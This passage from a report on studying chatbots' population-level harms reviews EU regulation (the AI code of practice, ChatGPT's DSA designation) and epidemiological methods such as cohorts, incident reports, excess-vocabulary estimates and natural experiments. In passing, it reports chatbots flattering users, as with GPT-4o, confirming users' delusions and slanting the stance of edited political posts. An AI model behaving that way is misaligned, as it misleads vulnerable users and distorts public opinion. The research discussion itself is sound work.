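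It is unclear whether these duties cover gradual effects on public opinion. The code names four risks that every company must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". If a company deliberately used its chatbot to influence an election, that would fit this definition. An unintended slant like the one Tsirtsis and colleagues found might not, even if it shifted opinion as much.

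Parts of the code support a broader reading. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, and the code's examples include risks to public mental health and democratic processes. It lists the number of users as a possible source of risk and mentions risks that grow with a model's reach. It also directs companies to consider likely growth in adoption, which is necessary for foreseeing harms that depend on how widely a model is used.

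The main obstacle is that a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and many of the harms in earlier sections do not depend on such capabilities. Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model, reversed the stance of posts more often than the newer GPT-5.6 Luna on most of the topics compared earlier. A widely used but outdated chatbot could also make people's writing more alike or flatter both sides of a quarrel.

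This ambiguity reflects a dispute during the drafting of the code. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reports considerable tension over whether it should focus on extreme risks or give equal attention to wider social harms. The four named risks mostly reflect the first view. The paper notes that harmful manipulation overlaps with risks already covered by another European law, the Digital Services Act (DSA).

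### Access to data under the Digital Services Act

The DSA is better suited to addressing gradual social effects because its strictest duties depend on how many people use a service, not on how advanced its technology is. These duties apply to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. This was the first such designation of an AI chatbot, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026).

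OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with additional duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. It will have to assess and reduce risks to users' physical and mental well-being, minors, fundamental rights, elections and public security, among others, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission will also gain powers to investigate how ChatGPT works. A harm need not be deliberate or specific to advanced models to fall under these categories.

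However, the designation may not cover everything people do with ChatGPT. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, only part of the chatbot's total, and that many conversations involve no web search. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment. If the Commission disagreed, the assessment might cover how ChatGPT selects news sources but leave out how it responds to someone who asks for advice about a quarrel or a delusion.

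The DSA also gives outside researchers two ways to get data. Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can access through the service's interface. This is useful for studying social networks, where many posts are public, but less useful for studying ChatGPT, because most conversations are private. Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request other data to study systemic risks or check whether a company's countermeasures work. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is already using Article 40(4) to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries reduce visits to news sites.

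A vetted researcher might ask how often ChatGPT's edits changed the stance of political posts in the weeks before an election, or how often its replies confirmed a delusion before and after an update. Totals from OpenAI's own classifiers would be of limited use without the classifiers' error rates. It would be better if researchers could run their own classifiers on conversations inside OpenAI's systems and have reviewers bound by confidentiality check a random sample of the flagged conversations. The researchers could then publish the rates, with margins of error, without any conversation leaving the company.

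## Epidemiological methods

Epidemiologists look for the causes of disease by comparing people who have had more and less exposure to something, such as tobacco smoke. To study AI this way, they first have to define what counts as exposure.

### Personal and ambient exposure

Personal exposure to AI comes from using it, while ambient exposure also reaches people who never use it. Parikh and colleagues took these terms from air pollution research, where ambient exposure is the concentration of a pollutant in the air a city shares, and personal exposure is the amount one resident breathes in.

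Researchers can measure personal exposure in individuals and follow them over time. To study ambient exposure, they have to compare places or periods with different levels of it. Comparing places works less well for AI than for pollution, because one model update can change the exposure of millions of people wherever they live.

Hours of use are a crude measure of personal exposure. Parikh and colleagues propose also recording which tools people have access to, which they use, what they use them for and how much they depend on them. Two people who each spend an hour a day with a chatbot may face very different risks if one is fixing code and the other is looking for comfort. People also misjudge their own digital habits, so researchers need to check survey answers against records from phones.

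Company data leave out non-users, and Parikh and colleagues compare relying on them to studying the effects of smoking with data only on cigarette buyers. In a representative survey of 1,163 American adults, 73% of those without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. Better-educated people also tend to be healthier, so AI users could look healthier than non-users even if AI had no effect on health.

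### Following people over time

In a cohort study, researchers record people's exposure and then see who becomes ill. Parikh and colleagues, for example, outline a study of chatbots and depression among 13- to 17-year-olds with no previous diagnosis. Researchers would track each teenager's chatbot use for 12 months through questionnaires and app records. They would count a new case of depression when a teenager received a clinical diagnosis or scored at least 11 on a standard questionnaire, and would adjust for earlier mental health, family circumstances, social media use and friendships.

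If 5% of light users and 6% of heavy users became depressed within a year, researchers would need about 8,000 teenagers in each group for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Self-selection is a harder problem, because teenagers who are prone to depression may seek out chatbots for support. Suppose that chatbots have no effect on depression, that a fifth of teenagers are lonely, and that 15% of lonely teenagers become depressed within a year, compared with 3% of the others. If 60% of the lonely teenagers and 20% of the others use chatbots heavily, 8.1% of heavy users will become depressed, compared with 4.3% of everyone else, so heavy use will appear to nearly double the risk.

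Researchers could remove this false effect by comparing heavy and light users separately among lonely teenagers and among the rest, but only if they had measured loneliness well and at the start of the study. If chatbots made some teenagers lonely and the loneliness then made them depressed, adjusting for loneliness measured halfway through the year would hide a real harm.

Time with a chatbot also replaces something else, such as sleep or time with friends, and it is difficult to separate the effect of using the chatbot from the effect of losing that sleep or company. The chatbot may also change during the year. Researchers could record which model each teenager used each month, but if everyone moved to a new model in June, its effect would be hard to distinguish from that of the summer holidays.

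### Incident reports

Drug regulators collect reports of suspected side effects from patients and doctors, which can reveal a problem sooner than a cohort study. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how VAERS, the American system for vaccines, compares the frequency of reports with an expected baseline. Doctors noticed early on that some people developed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after a COVID-19 vaccination. Later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the higher risk was limited to younger men.

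Regulators often don't know how many people have taken a drug. Disproportionality analysis avoids this problem by comparing what people report about different products. Here is an invented example for chatbots:

| | Reports of delusions | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |
| All other chatbots | 60 | 5,940 | 6,000 |

Delusions make up 4% of reports about chatbot A and 1% of reports about the other chatbots, a ratio of 4. Drug-safety analysts often investigate when this ratio is at least 2 and there are at least three cases.

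The ratio does not mean that chatbot A's users are four times as likely to have delusions. News coverage of one case could prompt more people to report similar ones. If a faulty update led to 1,000 extra complaints about lost files, the ratio would fall to 2 even though just as many users had delusions. If every chatbot caused delusions equally often, the ratio would be 1 however common they were, so disproportionality analysis can miss a harm that all the products share. Rose made a similar argument that studies of individuals would miss the harm of smoking if everyone smoked.

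Comparing reports with a baseline rate avoids that problem but requires an estimate of how many cases to expect. Suppose that 1 person in 5,000 develops psychosis each year. Among 100 million users, that would be 20,000 people a year even if chatbots had no effect. The almost 300 documented cases of delusional spirals mentioned earlier would not stand out against that number, though their details may suggest that a chatbot contributed.

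As of June 2025, Dai and colleagues knew of no widely used system that combined individual reports about a particular AI product and acted on the patterns. Existing AI incident databases mostly collect news events. OpenAI learned of GPT-4o's flattery partly because users posted examples on Twitter, where funny or alarming ones spread easily. The company did not respond comparably at the time to stories on Reddit about people developing "spiritual delusions" during long ChatGPT conversations.

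A better reporting system would still collect only harms that people notice and connect with AI. People are unlikely to report that their essay resembles a stranger's or that an assistant has slightly shifted their opinion.

### Surveys and excess measures

Repeated surveys can detect changes that nobody reports. If a different sample of 10,000 people answers the same national survey each year, the survey has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.04 standard deviations between two years. It also covers people who never use AI. However, Parikh and colleagues found no nationally representative survey that linked AI use to health outcomes.

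Another approach is to compare actual outcomes with those expected from earlier trends. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers estimated excess mortality by subtracting the expected number of deaths from the actual number. Their estimates included deaths that no doctor had attributed to the virus.

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, applied the same logic to words. They used 15.1 million abstracts (summaries of research papers) published between 2010 and 2024, and took three steps:

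1. For each word, they calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained it.
2. They extended the trend between 2021 and 2022 to 2024, which gave the share they would expect without chatbots. If a word had been in decline, they assumed that its use would stay level.
3. They subtracted the expected share from the actual one.

The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. If chatbots caused the whole excess, people had used them on at least 5.2% of abstracts. "Delves" was 28 times as common as expected, but it had been so rare that its excess in percentage points was smaller.

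Counting abstracts that contain at least one of several such words gives a higher minimum estimate. A set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", had an excess of 13.4 percentage points, and a separate set of 291 rarer words had an excess of 13.6. Kobak and colleagues concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. A new research topic probably does not explain the excess, because almost all the excess words that year were style words. During the pandemic, they had been mostly subject words, such as "respiratory".

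The true share was probably much higher. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, point out that many abstracts would have contained the marker words anyway. In December 2025, 50% of the abstracts in their collection contained "these", compared with an expected 33%. A model can add the word only to abstracts that would otherwise lack it, which is 67% of them. To produce a rise of 17 points, it must have edited at least 17/67, or 25%, of all abstracts. In general,

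share edited ≥ (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If the set of words is large, nearly every AI-edited text contains at least one of them, so this minimum is close to the true share. By this method, 31% of abstracts in 2024 showed signs of AI assistance. The figure for full papers, which offer more places to use AI, reached 89% in December 2025.

The estimate depends on a forecast of how people would have written without chatbots, and such forecasts get less reliable with time. Suppose that 97% of papers contain a marker word and the expected share is 80%. The formula then gives 85%. But if authors had also picked up these words from what they read, so that 90% of papers would now contain one even without AI editing, the correct figure would be 70%. Authors who avoid words that sound like AI would make the estimate too low. Holzwarth and colleagues find it reassuring that their results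 broadly agree with surveys, including one from mid-2025 in which more than 70% of respondents used AI to help them write.

These figures measure exposure, not harm, but the same data also show writing becoming more alike. Before 2023, the marker words were much rarer in papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers than in papers from English-speaking countries. By 2025, they were almost equally common in both.

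Researchers could use the same method to look for an excess of hospital admissions for psychosis, for example. The count would include people who had never told a doctor about their chatbot use, but an excess would not show that chatbots were the cause.

### Comparing changes between groups

An interrupted time series is a common way to test for a cause. Researchers measure an outcome many times before and after a known event, and check whether its level or trend changes at that date. The method fails if something else that affects the outcome happens at the same time.

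*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026), a study of 4.3 million conversations from three public collections, shows that an outside event can change people's conversations with chatbots. After the Associated Press called the 2024 American presidential election for Donald Trump, American users' political messages became more opinionated, more emotional and more extreme. Conversations outside the United States showed no comparable change, which suggests that the election was the cause. If a company had updated its chatbot on the morning of the call, researchers comparing its users before and after could have wrongly attributed the change to the update.

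The difference-in-differences method uses a comparison group in this way. Suppose that chatbots become available in one country but not in its neighbour, and researchers measure average loneliness in both on a 100-point scale:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with chatbots | 40 | 45 | +5 |
| Country without | 36 | 39 | +3 |
| Difference | 4 | 6 | +2 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is 2 points, because loneliness rose by 5 points in the first country and by 3 in the second, which had no chatbots. Looking only at the first country would give an estimate of 5, and comparing the two countries only afterwards would give 6. The estimate of 2 relies on the parallel trends assumption, which is that loneliness would have risen equally in both countries without chatbots. Researchers can't test this directly, but they can check whether loneliness changed by similar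 amounts in both countries in earlier years.

The estimate is also wrong if AI affects the comparison group. Suppose AI-written posts cross the border and make the neighbours 1 point lonelier. Other causes then account for only 2 points of their rise, so the true effect in the first country is 3 points. The method gives 2 because it also subtracts the 1 point that AI caused among the neighbours.

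### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

A natural experiment is an outside event that changes people's exposure for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Facebook's early growth came close to being one. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004, then spread to other American colleges one at a time before opening to the public in September 2006. Only students with an email address from an approved college could join.

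Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, combined the dates of Facebook's arrival at 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national survey of student health. They compared changes in mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes at colleges that had not. Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which Braghieri and colleagues equate to a rise in the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%.

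A trial that randomized individuals would need about 2,200 people per arm to detect an effect of that size. The college study compared whole communities, so it captured the effect on students whose friends had joined as well as on users. It also followed students for up to two and a half years after Facebook arrived, much longer than trials that had people give up social media.

More selective colleges got Facebook earlier, so the rollout was not random. Because the method compares changes, fixed differences between colleges would not distort the result, but it would be distorted if mental health was already getting worse faster at the selective colleges. Braghieri and colleagues therefore also allowed the groups of colleges to follow different linear trends. In another test, they compared students at the same college in the same survey who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths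 of time, and found that the harm grew with exposure.

Students reported the outcomes themselves, and Facebook then lacked many features it has now. Even so, this is stronger evidence of a harm to whole communities than anything yet available for chatbots. ChatGPT became available in most of the world on the same day, which left few similar communities without access to compare. But schools and employers introduce their own AI systems at different times, which would allow similar studies if researchers measured the outcomes before the systems arrived.

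### Bans and outages

A ban can create a comparison group after a product has spread. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 31 March 2023, and access returned on 28 April. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) used public records from the code-sharing site GitHub for more than 36,000 people to compare the work of software developers in Italy with that of developers in Austria, France and Spain.

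In the first two working days of the ban, less experienced Italian developers were about 10% more likely to record any output. The effect then shrank. Experienced developers' total output did not change systematically, but they did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs. ChatGPT may have slowed down beginners, who found it harder to spot its mistakes. But AI has since become much better at programming, so the result is weak evidence about today's tools.

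The study covered only four working days on each side of the ban, because Easter followed. Developers could also use Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard or GitHub's own coding assistant, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative evidence that people got around the ban by hiding their location.

These workarounds make small effects much harder to detect. An earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), noted that there were no reliable data on how widely people used ChatGPT. Suppose 10% of developers used it and half of them got around the ban, so that only 5% lost access. If losing access changed their output by 0.2 standard deviations, the average across all developers would change by 0.01 standard deviations, and detecting that would take about 160,000 people in each country.

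*Beyond Code* (2025) also studied developers on GitHub, with France and Portugal as the comparison. It used both the start and the end of the ban. A change caused by losing ChatGPT should usually reverse once access returned on 28 April, and an unrelated event in early April would be unlikely to produce a reversal on that date.

Outages are short, so they can reveal effects that appear within hours, such as the changes in trading that the Financial Stability Board cited, but not whether years of use have made people lonelier or less skilled. Outages may also be more likely when demand is unusually high, so ordinary hours are not always a fair comparison.

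### When the comparison group creates the effect

The choice of comparison group can produce an apparent effect by itself. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, studied almost 6.9 million posts and comments in Reddit's largest political forum. They compared the three months before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Because everyone on Reddit could get ChatGPT at about the same time, they used the same months a year earlier as the comparison group.

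The researchers scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), based on phrases that each party used in Congress in 2021. They concluded that ChatGPT had made liberal-leaning authors more liberal and conservative-leaning authors more conservative. The effect was large enough to move a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30% on its side.

However, the result comes almost entirely from the comparison year:

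| Authors | Change in 2021–22, without ChatGPT | Change in 2022–23, with ChatGPT | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-leaning | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Conservative-leaning | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |

Neither group's average moved much when ChatGPT came out. Both had moved towards the centre a year earlier, and under this method, the absence of that movement in 2022–23 counts as polarization.

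The way the researchers classified commenters may explain the earlier movement. They labelled people liberal- or conservative-leaning based on comments from June to 1 December 2021, a period that includes the "before" months of the comparison year. Someone who happened to use a few liberal-sounding phrases that autumn would count as liberal-leaning and then probably seem more moderate in the winter. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. It would not affect 2022–23 in the same way, because both halves of that comparison came long after the classification period.

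Regression to the mean should be stronger among people who comment rarely, because a few phrases can determine their average. The estimated effect was about four times as large among less active commenters. Wang and colleagues attribute this to greater use of ChatGPT, citing changes in those commenters' writing style. But their averages also barely changed after ChatGPT's release, moving by 0.0002 or less.

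Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with false release dates and found no polarization. This check is not conclusive, because changing the date does not by itself correct how they sorted the commenters. A better test would classify each year's commenters by their comments from the summer just before. ChatGPT may still have polarized some people, but this comparison is weak evidence that it did.

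Wang and colleagues also found that comments became slightly less hostile. They did not sort authors by hostility, so the same problem should affect this result less. But the American midterm elections took place on 8 November 2022, within the "before" months, and there were none in 2021. Hostility may have fallen because the campaign was over.

### Updates that reach everyone at once

Model updates happen often and at known dates, so researchers can try to use them as natural experiments. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) used them to look for a feedback loop between people and AI. The paper argues that a model learns people's beliefs, repeats them to its users, and then learns from those users again. People treat the model's answer as independent evidence, although it partly reflects what they have told it. Their confidence can then grow without new evidence until the whole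 population has settled on a false belief.

In their mathematical model, one AI system exchanges beliefs with N − 1 people. The system gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the system's belief a weight of λ₂. Lock-in occurs when

(N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂ > 1

With both weights at 0.01, the threshold is 10,000 people. Users in a trial of 5,000 would converge on the truth, while a population of 20,000 would become confident in something false. This harm would appear only at scale, but the result assumes that the weights stay the same as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each person's opinion less weight in a larger group.

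To look for signs of the loop, they analysed 837,989 conversations from WildChat, a collection of messages that people sent to ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main measure of diversity depends on the size of the branch that two randomly chosen concepts share, and ranges from 0 if the concepts are identical to 1 if they are unrelated. In a tree of a million concepts, it would be 0.5 if every pair shared a branch of 1,000 concepts.

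The researchers then checked whether the trend in diversity bent downwards when the website switched to a new version of GPT. The trend for concepts related to morality, politics or religion did so at all three switches they could test. The switches usually came later than OpenAI's releases, so publicity about a new model is a less likely explanation.

Other results were mixed. Over the whole period, the diversity of these concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users, all six versions of the test pointed towards lower diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant, and neither of those used the main measure.

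The study also had no unexposed comparison group, because everyone using a given model on the website moved to the new version at the same time. The new version may have been better at certain tasks, which could have led people to bring it a narrower range of requests even if their beliefs had not changed. Other things may have changed around the same dates, and with only three dates, one coincidence matters a great deal. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they do not know why diversity fell.

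An AI company could run a much better test by releasing an update in randomly chosen regions several months before the others. Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could use a browser extension that randomly alters a chatbot's replies. Either design could show how people respond to a different model, but not the whole feedback loop, because later models learn from users in every region.

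### What a credible finding would need

In 1965, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine considerations for judging whether an association is causal. Some are more useful than others for harms spread thinly across a population.

The strength of the association does little to show causation here. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer more than tenfold, and a hidden difference between smokers and non-smokers could hardly explain so large an effect. Facebook's estimated effect on depression was a relative increase of 8%. A small difference between the groups could produce that, so the strength of the evidence depends mostly on how well the study rules out such differences.

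Timing is more useful, because a harm that began before people used chatbots, as the decline of Stack Overflow did, must have had other causes at first. Researchers need several years of data from before the exposure to separate an old trend from a new effect, and they have to measure the outcome the same way throughout.

Bradford Hill also asked whether more exposure goes with more harm. For a harm that depends on how many people in a community use AI, researchers should look for this pattern across communities. If average distress rose by 1 point in regions where AI use grew by 20 percentage points, and by 2 points where it grew by 40, that would be consistent with such a harm. But regions with more graduates probably adopt AI faster and may differ in other ways.

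A specific prediction can help rule out those other explanations. Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank, but not about their peers' use of other drugs. This fits the kind of content on Facebook at the time, and a general decline in students' mood would not explain it. Researchers studying AI-edited posts could similarly use tests of the model alone to predict on which topics opinion should shift, and in which direction. If opinion moved as predicted on those topics and stayed the same on topics where the model had no slant, coincidence would be a much less likely explanation.

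The finding should also recur in studies with different weaknesses. To test whether chatbots increase loneliness, researchers could use a cohort study, a comparison of regions that got a chatbot at different times, and a trial in which whole groups stop using it. If lonely people are more likely to choose chatbots, that would bias the cohort study but not a properly randomized trial. The case for harm would be stronger if loneliness fell after people stopped using the chatbot, but if it didn't, the harm might still be real and slow to reverse.

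Much of the necessary data does not exist. Parikh and colleagues wrote in 2026 that nobody had yet established long-term cohorts linking AI use to health outcomes. The survey of 3,533 Japanese adults described earlier followed people for only six months and measured well-being rather than illness. A cohort that starts now can't show what its members were like before chatbots existed. Health studies that were following people before November 2022 have that information, and adding a few questions about AI use would cost far less than starting a new cohort.
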